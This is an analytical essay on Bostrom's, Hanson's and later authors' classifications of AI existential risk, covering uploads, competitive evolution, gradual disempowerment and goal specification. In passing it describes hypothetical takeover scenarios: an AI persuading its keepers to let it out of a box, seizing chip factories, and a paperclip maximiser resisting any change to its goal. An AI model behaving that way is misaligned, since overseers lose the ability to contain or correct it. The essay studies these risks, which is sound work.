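AI is most prominent among the shrieks. The first entry, takeover by a "transcending upload", requires uploads to come before human-level AI. One upload then has to improve itself so suddenly that everyone else is still at a roughly human level, and it has to be determined to keep others from uploading. Its intelligence might allow it to invent new technologies rapidly, and the posthuman world would then reflect the preferences of one egoistical person. This scenario requires no programming error, because a perfect upload would preserve the values that cause the disaster.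 The only defences would therefore be to choose the person carefully or to stop any single upload from getting so far ahead.

The second entry, flawed superintelligence, is one sentence long and describes a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and carries out the faulty goals it was given. The programming mistake is the same as in the bang, and Bostrom does not say what happens to the human population. Because he divides this mistake between two classes, its fourth place among the bangs does not show how likely he thought it was overall.

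The third scenario is a repressive world government, which a group could establish by controlling the first superintelligence. If the machine arises suddenly and is powerful enough to take over the world, the future may reflect only the "idiosyncratic values" of its owners or designers. Bostrom's group needs only one machine, whereas Kaczynski's elite controls many large systems.

AI plays a smaller part in the whimpers. In an appendix, Bostrom suggests that uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly, speeding up an evolutionary competition that destroys what we value. But he also names a friendly superintelligence as a possible safeguard.

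### Two footnotes on holding humanity back and on robot wars

The main list of crunches does not include AI. It consists of exhausted resources, a world government or other fixed order that stops progress, "dysgenic" pressures, technical difficulties too great to overcome, and something unforeseen. A footnote to the last item considers a badly programmed superintelligence that decides to hold humanity back indefinitely. Bostrom thinks it "questionable" whether this could count as a whimper. To count as one, the superintelligence would have to be so limited that it was not itself a form of posthumanity; otherwise the case would be a shriek.

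"Whimper" is almost certainly a slip for "crunch". The footnote belongs to the list of crunches, and a whimper by definition requires a posthuman civilization, so requiring the machine to fall short of posthumanity would make no sense. The word appears in the journal version and remains in the later HTML version on Bostrom's website, although the later version corrects other errors. For example, its preceding footnote gives the yield of the Hiroshima bomb as about 16 kilotons instead of 2.

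Even with the right word, the footnote leaves little room for AI among the crunches, because a machine limited enough to fall short of posthumanity might not be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. A less capable AI could still hold humanity back, for instance by running the surveillance that keeps a government in power. Bostrom says that advanced surveillance or mind control might protect a world government from revolt, but does not connect this with AI.

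In a footnote to the catch-all entry among the shrieks, Bostrom dismisses Warwick's idea of humans losing a war against robots. His dismissal covers only a conventional war against machines of roughly human ability, whereas the AI scenario among the bangs is not limited in either way. His fear of AI depends on its intellectual superiority, and he gives machines without it almost no chance of exterminating us.

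### One faulty goal with four outcomes

Programmers who want an AI to settle mathematical questions might mistakenly make this its supergoal. The AI would then work only to settle as many questions as it could.

If an AI quickly becomes able to rebuild the solar system as a computer, it does so and everyone dies, which Bostrom calls a bang. An AI that is brilliant at mathematics and at protecting its own hardware, but mediocre at everything else, could instead seize the world's chip factories and disable every other powerful computer, so that nothing competes with it for electricity. People would go on farming and raising children, but humanity would never develop further. This is a crunch, as long as the AI is too limited to count as posthuman.

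A more capable machine might have a use for people. It could enhance their minds and lengthen their lives while removing their interest in everything except proofs, which would be a shriek. Or it could begin as a minor partner in a rich posthuman civilization and take a slightly larger share of the available energy every century, until after a million years there might be none left for anything except calculation. This would be a whimper if nobody could reverse the process once it had started.

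The programmers made the same mistake each time, and the same correction would have prevented all four outcomes. The class changed only with the machine's abilities, whether it had a use for people, and how fast it took over. Bostrom's classes are therefore of little help to an engineer deciding what to fix. Yudkowsky's types of friendliness failure are more useful for that, but they don't show how much of the future would be lost.

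### Would an AI that kills everyone cause a bang?

Bostrom defines a bang as the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth. His example, the calculator story, does not clearly meet this definition, because humankind is dead but a superintelligence that people built on Earth is still working on its problem.

One answer, that a machine is not alive, is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Bostrom allows that a superintelligence could count as a form of posthumanity, and he expects a successful upload to be conscious, so he did not think that running on a computer excluded a mind from the future he valued. If the calculating machine is a form of posthumanity, its takeover is a shriek, however many people it kills. The robot war raises the same problem because the robots would outlive us, which might be why Bostrom mentions it among the shrieks.

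Another answer is to read the definition as being about humans. Bostrom encourages this reading when he writes that an existential risk is one "where humankind as a whole is imperiled". *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, treats the two wordings as separate definitions. The one about humankind has objective criteria, while the other is "thoroughly normative" and leaves it unclear what counts as intelligent life. Its example is a volcanic winter that lasts for decades and kills every human but no chimpanzees. An AI that kills everyone is a harder case because the surviving AI is more intelligent than the humans were.

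The human reading would also be awkward for Bostrom. If everyone gradually and willingly became an upload or some other enhanced being, *Homo sapiens* might disappear, and he would not want to call that a disaster.

Slow extinction is also hard to classify, since a bang has to be fairly sudden. In Moravec's forecast, robot industries gradually price humans out of existence. If humans died out over several centuries and the robots did not count as posthuman, none of the four classes would fit, because there would be no sudden disaster, no surviving humans and no posthuman civilization.

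These problems do not affect whether the cases are existential risks. An AI that destroys humankind to finish a calculation has permanently and drastically curtailed humanity's potential, whether or not the AI is alive. But the problems do matter for estimating the probability of extinction, because the estimate changes if the main AI scenario moves to another class. They also matter to people who, like the AI researchers Leslie mentions, think machines might be worthy successors. These people could regard the killing as a terrible crime and still believe that the future had been saved. Arguing with them requires saying what makes a future worth having.

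### What counts as a shriek

Bostrom concedes that we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks unless we know what is desirable. He thinks some would qualify under most reasonable interpretations of "desirable". A selfish upload that keeps everyone else out is a strong candidate.

Bostrom's own example shows how broad the class of shrieks can be. If a desirable posthuman world must include as many as possible of the people alive now, then any delay long enough for almost all of them to die would be a shriek, unless cryonics had preserved them. Without cryonics, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would be a major existential risk. On this view, he adds, the 150,000 deaths that occur every day are already part of a disaster. He does not try to settle whether the view is correct, but if it is, a laboratory that spent eighty years making superintelligence safe would cause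 a shriek through the delay.

The group that controls the first superintelligence is also a difficult case. If its members built a world around their religious convictions, other believers might call it a triumph. Bostrom says the regime in this scenario might rest on "mistaken" convictions, but only someone who already knows which convictions are right can apply that label.

The definition also fits the worst outcomes oddly. Bostrom says that the selfish upload's world could be "worse than worthless", and such a world would not contain even a narrow band of what is desirable. The class is defined by how much good is missing and does not separately count the harm present. An AI that kept people alive to torment them would therefore be in the same class as one that let them live pleasantly within tight limits. Even where the missing good is the only issue, the definition has no threshold.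 Cremer and Kemp ask how severe a loss of potential has to be, and how likely to be permanent, before it counts, and "extremely narrow" does not specify either.

### The 25 percent estimate

Bostrom gave no probability for an AI disaster. His subjective opinion at the time was that it would be "misguided" to put the probability of an existential disaster of any kind below 25 percent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He gave no time frame for this estimate, although the next paragraph of the paper discusses the greatest risks over a couple of centuries or less.

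Bostrom based the figure on a general impression of the dangers in his lists and on indirect arguments, such as the one from the absence of any visible extraterrestrial civilization, rather than adding up the entries. He wrote that he had no room for the details. Bracewell had complained that Leslie's estimate did not follow from Leslie's list, and Bostrom's does not follow from his lists either. Bostrom did not think much depended on the exact number, and wrote that even at 1 percent the subject would deserve very serious attention because so much is at stake.

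The rankings are also matters of judgment. Cremer and Kemp argue that the field favours speculative dangers such as AI over better-documented ones such as climate change, because it is easier to tell a seemingly complete story in which the speculative ones kill everyone. In 2002 Bostrom put runaway global warming last of the eleven bangs. His AI scenario avoids the good-story bias he warned about, since it ends before anyone can fight back and would make a poor film. That does not answer Cremer and Kemp's criticism, because a story can be too neat without being entertaining.

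### The case for an early superintelligence

Although Bostrom described many AI disasters, he wanted superintelligence early. He argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, governments probably cannot prevent people from developing it, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But he thought governments and others might be able to influence the order in which technologies arrive. He called this differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers.

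Bostrom counts superintelligence as a protective technology. It could advise people on policy, and it would speed up progress in nanotechnology, shortening the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and adequate defences against them. Nanotechnology would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence if it came first. The main exception Bostrom allows is that nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, which matters if uploads are a better route to superintelligence than AI. He says that we will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point "no matter what".

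A small calculation brings out what the argument assumes. Let s be the probability that superintelligence causes an existential disaster, n the probability that nanotechnology does so if it comes first, and m the smaller probability that it does so when a superintelligence is there to help. The chances of surviving both technologies are:

Superintelligence first: (1 − s)(1 − m)

Nanotechnology first: (1 − n)(1 − s)

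Because m is smaller than n, the first figure is higher for any s below 1. With invented values of 20 percent for s and n and 5 percent for m, humanity's chance of survival is 76 percent if superintelligence comes first and 64 percent if nanotechnology does. Bostrom can therefore call superintelligence very dangerous and still want it first without contradicting himself.

However, the argument requires s to be the same in both cases. If people hurry to build a superintelligence, they have less time to get its goals right. In this example, if haste raises s above about 33 percent, it is better for nanotechnology to come first. Even if we must face a danger eventually, how well prepared we are may depend on when it comes. The document Bostrom cites on badly programmed superintelligence describes many safeguards that somebody would still have to develop.

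In his policy proposals, Bostrom recommends funding for asteroid mapping, outside review of risky physics experiments and better monitoring of epidemics. He also defends a preemptive strike, as a last resort, on a country that refuses to regulate nanotechnology. For AI, he only advises getting superintelligence early and refers to Yudkowsky.

### Does the scheme presuppose transhumanism?

The paper's transhumanist and utilitarian values have attracted the most criticism. Beard and Torres call the commitment to these values a primary limitation of this early research, because few people share the goal of filling the universe with enhanced beings, and most would find a field with that aim absurd. They grant that this does not necessarily make the research's claims untrue, but think the commitment confined researchers to a few risks, mostly technological, and made it harder for them to work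 with others.

Under the definition, extinction in a nuclear war is a disaster, and so is a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp object to this because they doubt that many people would see the two as morally equivalent. To show that the underlying values are unusual, they cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent of whom were men. We can't tell from that survey how many other people would agree with the transhumanists, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows. They also argue on political grounds that a powerful and unrepresentative minority should not tie a subject that affects everyone to its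 own beliefs.

The criticism affects the case for early superintelligence. Joy wanted people to give up some kinds of research, which could leave the world with neither superintelligence nor dangerous nanotechnology. Bostrom thinks bans would fail, but under his scheme permanent abstention would be a crunch even if everyone complied. He concludes that without technology the chance of avoiding existential disaster is nil. For someone who does not share his values, the calculation above leaves out a third option that avoids both s and n, and the remaining objection to that option is practical, since a ban is hard to enforce.

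Bostrom's best defence is that most of the AI entries do not depend on transhumanism. Beard and Torres write that every mainstream ethical theory seems to condemn causing human extinction, or even allowing it, although most give this less weight than utilitarianism does. People who care about freedom or equality but have no interest in enhancing themselves would likewise object to the AI shrieks, in which a selfish upload, a faulty machine or a small clique rules permanently. The case of an AI going wrong that depends most on transhumanism is the machine that holds humanity back but otherwise leaves people in peace, and Bostrom put it in a footnote.

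In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the 2013 article that revised his classification, Bostrom argues that many theories of value give enormous expected value to even fairly small reductions in existential risk. Cremer and Kemp accept that different moral theories have reasons to care about extinction, but they see little evidence that many of those theories also put most of the value in the distant future. They propose studying the probability of extinction and catastrophe separately from the question of which futures are good. Risk analysis would then still cover the bangs, but much of the dispute over crunches, shrieks and whimpers would belong to ethics.

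They do see one advantage in Bostrom's approach over later definitions that refer to lost "potential" or "value" but leave those terms undefined. He states his transhumanist commitments openly, so readers who reject them can work out which of his disasters they would still want to prevent.

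## Uploads, outsourced minds and competitive evolution, 2002 to 2004

Most of the AI disasters in Bostrom's 2002 paper begin with a badly written program or a selfish ruler. The paper's main whimper requires neither, because ordinary competition can cause it even if every program works as intended and nobody wants the result. Bostrom drew on two papers by Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier worked in AI research.

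### Hanson on copying minds and settling space

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposes that AI proves so hard that people learn to copy a brain into a computer before they can write a comparable mind from scratch. Just as a programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding how the software works, someone who could model each small part of a brain and record all the connections might produce a working upload without knowing how brains think.

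Uploads could transform the economy because they can copy themselves. Hanson's example is an uploaded contract lawyer who considers making a copy. She might do so if the copy could earn enough to pay for its computer and have a life worth living. Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year and she would accept $10,000. She and her copies would keep making more copies until the growing number of lawyers pushed pay down close to $10,000. Even if only a few uploads reason this way, a large fraction of contract lawyers may end up as copies of one person.

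The population's values would change along with its wages. Most uploads would soon descend from the few people who were willing to work for the least and who valued life even when it was hard. Investors would speed this up by lending to candidates with extreme or pliable values, because they are the most likely to repay. Selection favours whatever earns a family of copies the highest long-term return, so reckless copying would lose out. Hanson therefore expects uploads to give up "frills" that do not make them more productive. Children would rarely be worth the cost, since an upload could copy a trained adult at once.

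Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applies similar reasoning to space. Colonists send "seeds" to other stars, and each colony grows for a while before launching its own. Claims to unreached stars are hard to enforce, so each star goes to whoever arrives first. The first colonists may have all sorts of values, but after enough generations, the only colonists left at the frontier are those who did whatever it took to move at the highest speed they could sustain. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He wanted to explain why astronomers see so many unused resources and no aliens, but the model also describes what our own descendants might become.

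The model depends on many generations of colonists competing without a common authority. In a March 1998 mailing-list exchange with Hanson, Wei Dai objected that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions and leave the interiors fairly untouched. Hanson doubted this would last long, but said it would take a model to find out. *Space races*, a later paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that colonists who travel very long distances at each step go through few generations, so selection has less opportunity to shape them.

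### The eleven steps of an evolutionary whimper

Bostrom turned these ideas into an existential risk in an appendix to the 2002 paper. He presents it as a suggestive narrative and not a proof. Condensed, its eleven steps are:

1. Evolution does not always lead to more complex life. It did on Earth, but nobody would be here to notice if it hadn't, so this one example tells us little.
2. Humans are still evolving, but too slowly for us to see much change.
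3. The main reason is that a human generation takes at least about fifteen years.
4. Uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly. They could also predict where competition was leading and change themselves in advance.
5. The activities we value may not be the most productive ones. "Hobbyists", who spend some of their resources on unproductive activities, would then be at a disadvantage.
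6. Hobbyists could lose in relative terms, by owning a shrinking share of all resources, or in absolute terms, by owning less and less until they die out.
7. With almost perfect property rights, hobbyists would lose only in relative terms. This would still be a whimper if it wasted enough potential.
8. Without such rights, hobbyists might die out.
9. The only way to prevent this may be to change which types succeed, for example by taxing everyone except the hobbyists.
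10. A single society cannot do this alone, because societies that spend nothing on hobbyists would outcompete it. The task may require a singleton, a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level.
11. A singleton could contain many different groups and ways of life, but it may never form. If it does not, and competition does not happen to favour what we value, the result may be a whimper.

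The argument depends heavily on its fifth step. Bostrom presumes that play evolved because it was once useful and worries that nothing guarantees it will stay useful, but he does not try to show that it won't. The argument therefore establishes a possibility, and how likely it is depends on what kinds of work and what kinds of mind will be most productive.

### The Mindless Outsourcers and All-Work-And-No-Fun

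In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes two worlds that this process could produce. He had circulated a draft in May 2001, which the 2002 appendix outlines.

In the Mindless Outsourcers scenario, neuroscience and AI advance until people can separate a mind into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload no longer needs to know arithmetic if it can rent a better arithmetic module. It can also hire a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to study its goals and run its life. Modules that follow a common standard are more productive because they can work with more partners. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking, as some people prefer to knit their own cardigans, gradually lose out to the rest. Eventually there may be single modules and enormous colonies of modules, but no human-like minds.

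Bostrom objects to this world because nobody in it would be conscious, not because machines have replaced biological humans. He thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a conscious mind runs on neurons or silicon. He draws a comparison with corporations and states, which are highly complex but, we generally assume, feel nothing, so we value them only for what they do for people. A civilization made up entirely of such structures could be immensely rich and inventive, but he writes that it would be, in a sense, an "uninhabited society", with nobody there to benefit.

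No single purchase in this scenario looks like a mistake, so it is hard to say when anyone should have stopped. Bostrom concedes that the scenario could fail because a mathematics module might work well only with a language module built to fit it, and both might have to fit the executive module. The most efficient bundle of abilities could then be about the size of a human mind. He sees no compelling reason to be confident of this, since human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons.

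In All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers may be conscious, but they do nothing except intense, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Humour, love, sport, art and friendship have become rare or disappeared because they no longer help anyone compete. The scenario leaves open whether the workers are miserable. Bostrom took up that question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he discussed whether maximally efficient work would be fun.

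### Why present comforts may not last

People today seem to be a counterexample, since they spend a lot of time on things that do not increase their number of descendants. Bostrom replies that human wishes are not adapted to present conditions. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could, but few men have that wish. Because people want relatively few children and take years to raise them, the economy has grown faster than the population and average incomes have risen.

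Uploads could remove both limits. Their numbers might double in days or less, faster than any economy could grow. Bostrom calculates that even expanding into space at the speed of light would not help for long, because the resources within reach would grow only as a power of time while the population grew exponentially. Unless something restrained reproduction, average income would fall to near subsistence, as it does for Hanson's contract lawyers.

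A more hopeful possibility is that play and art survive as signals that are hard to fake. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can bear, so it is reliable evidence of health. Jokes, music and parties may likewise signal intelligence, wealth or good allies. Future beings will still need to judge one another, so perhaps they will continue to make music.

Bostrom doubts that we can count on this. Many displays in nature help to attract mates, but uploads reproduce by copying. They might also have ways to prove their qualities that take fewer resources. A bank already prefers financial records to an expensive watch as proof of wealth, and an auditor could inspect an upload's mind directly. Even if extravagant signals survive, they may not be worth having. Rival chiefs of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, for example, publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth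 in potlatch ceremonies. Bostrom allows that future signals might be more like a nightingale's song than a toad's croak, but the reverse is equally possible.

### Relative and absolute loss

A calculation with invented growth rates shows how much depends on property rights. Hobbyists and maximizers, who put everything into growth, start with equal wealth. The hobbyists' wealth grows by 9 percent a year and the maximizers' by 10 percent. After t years, the hobbyists' share of the total is:

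1.09ᵗ / (1.09ᵗ + 1.10ᵗ)

The hobbyists' share of wealth falls from half to about 29 percent after 100 years and 1 percent after 500, but they still get 9 percent richer every year. If property is insecure and they lose a tenth of their holdings each year to theft or unfair laws, their wealth is multiplied by 1.09 × 0.9 = 0.981 annually and shrinks towards zero.

| Time | Hobbyists' share, secure property | Hobbyists' wealth, secure property | Hobbyists' wealth, a tenth lost each year |
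|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 100 years | 29% | About 5,500 | 0.15 |
| 500 years | 1% | About 5 billion billion | 0.00007 |

No economy could grow at 9 percent for 500 years, because the resources within reach are finite. By the time growth stops, the maximizers will own nearly everything, and they can then add to their wealth only at someone else's expense. Property rights would have to hold against overwhelmingly stronger neighbours for everyone else to keep what they own.

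In 2002 Bostrom wrote that a purely relative loss might or might not qualify as a whimper. In his 2004 paper he called it a disaster, because the maximizers would use up resources that hobbyists could have put to better use. But a falling share does not necessarily mean that resources are wasted. Bostrom says in the same paper that property-owning robots without feelings could benefit the hobbyists if the robots increased total resources. The damage depends on whether the maximizers create new wealth that the hobbyists can share in, or take matter and energy that the hobbyists would otherwise have reached. Hanson's race for unclaimed stars is the clearest case of such taking, and existing property rights do not prevent it because nobody owns the stars yet.

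### Why Bostrom wants a singleton

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that the problem can be left to the market, where people who value hobbies can spend their own money on them, much as people today choose between saving and holidays. First, maximizers might rob hobbyists, by force or by getting governments to pass unfair laws. Second, some hobbyists or their descendants might become maximizers, and unless as many changed in the other direction, the hobbyists would dwindle even if nobody robbed them. Third, a million people might all want hobbyists to exist in the distant future while each leaves it to the others to pay.

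Trying to prevent maximizers from appearing would not be enough. Error-correcting codes could prevent random copying mistakes, but people also change through learning, enhancement and new combinations of modules, and preventing all such change would make society static. Bostrom is also sure that some people alive now would happily give up leisure for an advantage. Sebastian Hagen, a member of the mailing list on which Bostrom announced the finished paper, said that adopting an all-work-and-no-fun mind might be among the first things he did after uploading.

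Bostrom therefore proposes to change what success depends on. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise conscious minds with varied interests, so that outsourcing continued only where it brought the greatest returns. But a country that did this would grow more slowly than its rivals, and if it foresaw this, it might abandon the policy before losing any ground. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it has no outside competitors. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or a moral code so widely shared that it enforces itself.

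War between hobbyists and maximizers might also end in a singleton. Bostrom does not expect all the hobbyists to be on one side, since some could join a coalition of maximizers in return for protection. Mind-scanning might allow all the coalition's members to bind themselves permanently to the agreement, so if the coalition won, its hobbyists would be safe forever. Bostrom prefers to reach a stable alliance without a war.

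This remedy creates dangers of its own. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, an outcome he had already counted as an existential risk in 2002. If the singleton is a superintelligence, humanity also has to get its goals right at the first attempt, and Yudkowsky wrote his 2001 design document to solve that problem. A singleton is worth having only if these dangers are smaller than the danger of a whimper, and Bostrom does not estimate either. He treats which policies to support now as a separate question. He suspected in 2002 that a competitive process might be impossible to stop once it had begun, so waiting is also risky.

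### Hanson's kinder verdict

Hanson describes much the same competition but reaches a more optimistic conclusion. He argues that uploads lower wages but increase total wealth, so people who own shares in the firms that lend to uploads could stop working and still grow richer. If politicians feel they must act, he would rather they taxed uploads and compensated the losers than banned copying. He thinks delay would make matters worse, because computers would be cheaper by then and the first few uploads could fill almost every job.

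Hanson tells readers who do not want to be highly copied uploads to expect their descendants to form "a rich but marginalized lineage". These descendants would keep their property but lose ground relative to others, which Bostrom calls a disaster. The two writers disagree less about what would happen than about how to judge it. Hanson considers whether the people and uploads who exist would be better off by their own standards. He points out that an upload who makes many poor copies has chosen them over one rich copy, much as parents choose children over leisure. Bostrom compares the outcome with the best possible use of the same resources.

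The appeal to the uploads' choices is weaker than the comparison with parents suggests. Hanson himself says that selection favours minds that accept hardship, and that investors may look for people with pliable values. If such minds approve of their lives, that is unsurprising and does not settle whether those lives are good. Hanson's optimism also depends on laws that enforce loans, widely shared ownership and politicians who compensate the right people, which he admits they often fail to do. He also acknowledges that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies tortured into slavery.

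### Would competition remove consciousness?

The Mindless Outsourcers scenario is a catastrophe only if consciousness disappears. On the same mailing list, Jeff Medina argued that engineers would gain nothing by removing qualia, the felt qualities of experience. He pointed out that blind people have no competitive advantage over sighted people. Michael Wilson replied on 1 October 2004 that human subjective experience depends on irrational habits and a poor view of one's own mind. He argued that a fully rational design would always get more done with the same computing power, though he thought that minds could also improve enormously without giving up subjectivity.

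Medina's argument covers a whole mind that loses one feature, whereas Bostrom's uploads replace their abilities one at a time with better services and might lose consciousness unintentionally along the way. Whether that would happen depends on which systems are conscious. If any system that plans and communicates well enough has experiences, a colony of modules may have them too. Wilson's claim about efficiency also assumes a particular account of subjectivity. Nobody in the exchange could settle the matter, but Bostrom can still make the modest, defensible point that competition rewards results and that we do not know whether the best way to get them involves conscious experience.

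### Gradual routes in recent work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process without uploads. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they needed people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread. As AI takes over these roles, the need disappears. This can happen without any AI seeking power, because firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and states that hesitate to automate fall behind their rivals. Governments funded by oil show how this might work, since they depend less on taxes and have less reason to listen to their citizens.

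Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, much as Bostrom did. In the relative version, people may be richer than ever while AI systems direct a growing part of the economy. In the absolute version, people cannot afford land, energy or other necessities because AI systems outbid them. Like Bostrom in 2004, they count even the relative version as an enormous loss of potential.

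However, Kulveit and colleagues worry that ordinary humans will lose influence, whereas Bostrom worried that no conscious or happy minds would remain. The competition they describe is between firms, states and ideas, so it can start long before anyone can copy a brain. They also see a problem with taxing AI to support people, a policy that resembles Bostrom's remedy. If citizens depend on government payments and the government depends on taxes from AI, the government has great power over its citizens and little need for them, so the tax would protect people only while the government continued to act in their interests. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring and strengthening human influence and limiting that of AI, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence.

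*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the usual "decisive" view, on which a superintelligence causes a single overwhelming event, with an "accumulative" one. On the second view, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken society until another shock makes it collapse. Bostrom's whimper is also gradual, but it involves no collapse, and the civilization may keep becoming more capable. In his scheme, the accumulative route could be a whimper only if society had already become posthuman. If people survived the collapse but never recovered, it would be a crunch.

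*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) combines the two ideas in one entry, "gradual loss of control". The definition mentions a critical event that triggers a catastrophe, as in Kasirzadeh's account, but the example is an economy in which people lose their jobs and can no longer afford to live. The paper classes the risk as unintentional and caused by many agents, which would also describe Bostrom's outsourcers.

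Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will make one another worse, and that together they may cause an existential catastrophe. Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world and that no AI has limitless ambitions, so the model excludes both Bostrom's singleton and his solar-system calculator. Unlike the whimper, it includes deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It is also a problem for Bostrom's method of adding the probabilities of separate disasters. If people could survive disinformation or unemployment alone but not both together, neither would appear on a list of existential disasters, and the total would leave out the danger from the combination.

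Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes feedback that reinforces the danger but omits feedback that would slow it. In their accounts, society moves towards disaster with little serious opposition, whereas people threatened by new technology have often organised, fought back and changed its course. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but argue that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion. This does not show that the companies would win. Bostrom allows for more resistance, including alliances, wars and taxes on maximizers, but he thinks it can succeed for long only if it is global.

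## How Bostrom, Rees and Posner placed AI between 2003 and 2004

A year after his paper on existential risks, Bostrom wrote a shorter one about superintelligence alone. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a six-page paper in a conference volume, Bostrom (2003) explained why such a machine would differ from other inventions and what goals its makers should give it. At about the same time, Martin Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, and Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, wrote books on catastrophe for general readers. Both were prominent authors from outside transhumanism, and superintelligent machines were a small part of both books.

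### Three ways to miss a philanthropic goal

Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might well have no rival. It could kill other agents, change their minds or block their attempts to interfere. Confining it to an isolated computer with only a text link to the outside might fail, because it might persuade its keepers to let it out. He cited Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiment as preliminary evidence, but this evidence is thin because a human played the machine. If nobody could stop the machine, the outcome would depend on its top goal, and Bostrom wanted that goal to be philanthropy towards at least all humans and probably many other sentient creatures.

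The builders could design the machine to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it, rather than everyone, much as in the 2002 shriek where a small group controls the first superintelligence. Hibbard raised a similar worry in the same year. Bostrom's partial answer is that the benefits could be so vast that even a tiny share would guarantee someone a very long and very good life, so selfish builders would give up almost nothing by sharing. But that should persuade only people who want comfort or long life, because a group that wants to rule, or to impose its religion on everyone, would lose something by sharing control.

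Builders who mean well could still make a big mistake in designing a machine's goal system. In Bostrom's example, a machine whose top goal is to make paperclips turns the whole Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. This became the best-known illustration in the field.

Bostrom first mentions paperclips earlier in the paper, to show that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives and could have a completely arbitrary goal as its only one. He argues only that such a mind is possible, and does not explain how a competent team would end up building it. His 2002 story of the solar-system calculator is more useful here because it identifies the error, which is turning a subgoal into a supergoal. The same error could explain the paperclip goal, since a manufacturer wants paperclips only in order to sell them, but Bostrom does not mention this.

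The mistake could also have a subtler result, in which the machine creates a world that "we might now judge as desirable" but that is a false utopia, where people have irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. Bostrom gives no example, so here is an invented one. A team asks the machine for a world without grief, and everyone the team consults approves. The machine stops people from forming attachments strong enough to cause grief. They live for centuries in good health and report that they are content.

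Bostrom names two causes, selfish builders and a design mistake. The mistake could have two results, which call for different precautions.

| Failure | What the builders want | What they would make of an honest plan | Place in the 2002 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine serves a small group | Advantage for themselves or their clients | It is what they ordered | Shriek: a small group rules through the first superintelligence |
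| Paperclips | The good of everyone | An obvious error | Bang or shriek: badly programmed superintelligence |
| False utopia | The good of everyone | It looks excellent | No entry of its own, though it fits the definition of a shriek |

An inspection would therefore detect the goal of making paperclips but not the false utopia. If the builders were selfish, it would be useless unless someone else carried it out.

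Two of the three failures were already in the 2002 paper. The third would also fit among that paper's shrieks, and a broad reading of the entry on a badly programmed superintelligence could include it. The new element is that people would choose this world and be pleased with it, whereas nobody asks for the whimper in the 2002 paper.

Bostrom warned that we should be careful what we wish for, "because we might get it". Yudkowsky had called stories about treacherous wishes mostly anthropomorphic, but that objection does not apply to Bostrom's warning. In the false utopia the wish itself was wrong, so the machine need not have twisted or misread it. Like a shriek, a false utopia is hard to identify without knowing what makes a future good.

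In the 2003 paper, Bostrom distinguishes AI failures by what the builders intended and where they went wrong, without using the categories of bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. This is closer to Yudkowsky's approach.

### Why a wrong goal would last

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will not deliberately stop being friendly. Like Yudkowsky in 2001, he reasons that it would judge any such change by its present goals. He writes that a true friend also wants to go on caring about you. Humans are a partial exception, since our drives compete and we may have no identifiable top goal. Bostrom takes this as a good reason to give a superintelligence an explicit top goal.

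The same argument applies to the paperclip maker, which Bostrom says would resist "with all its might" any attempt to alter its goal. So the architecture he recommends would preserve whatever goal the builders put in, good or bad. Yudkowsky had designed external reference semantics so that a mistaken goal could still be corrected.

Bostrom suggests that the builders need not spell out every detail of the goal. They could ask the superintelligence to estimate how they would have judged an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. This should help with careless wording, and it might expose a false utopia if wiser versions of ourselves would notice what was missing. However, the method works only if the superintelligence already has the goal of acting on the answer.

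Bostrom still concluded that humanity should develop superintelligence as soon as possible, for much the same reasons as in 2002, but he now added the phrase "with great care". He did not discuss what to do if a less careful rival is unwilling to wait as long as that care requires.

### Superintelligent computers in *Our Final Century*

Rees published *Our Final Century* in 2003. The American edition was titled *Our Final Hour*, and its subtitle includes the words "terror, error, and environmental disaster". Wellcome Collection's library record for *Our Final Hour* lists one chapter on asteroid impacts and another on "doomsday philosophers", but none of the listed chapter titles mentions AI.

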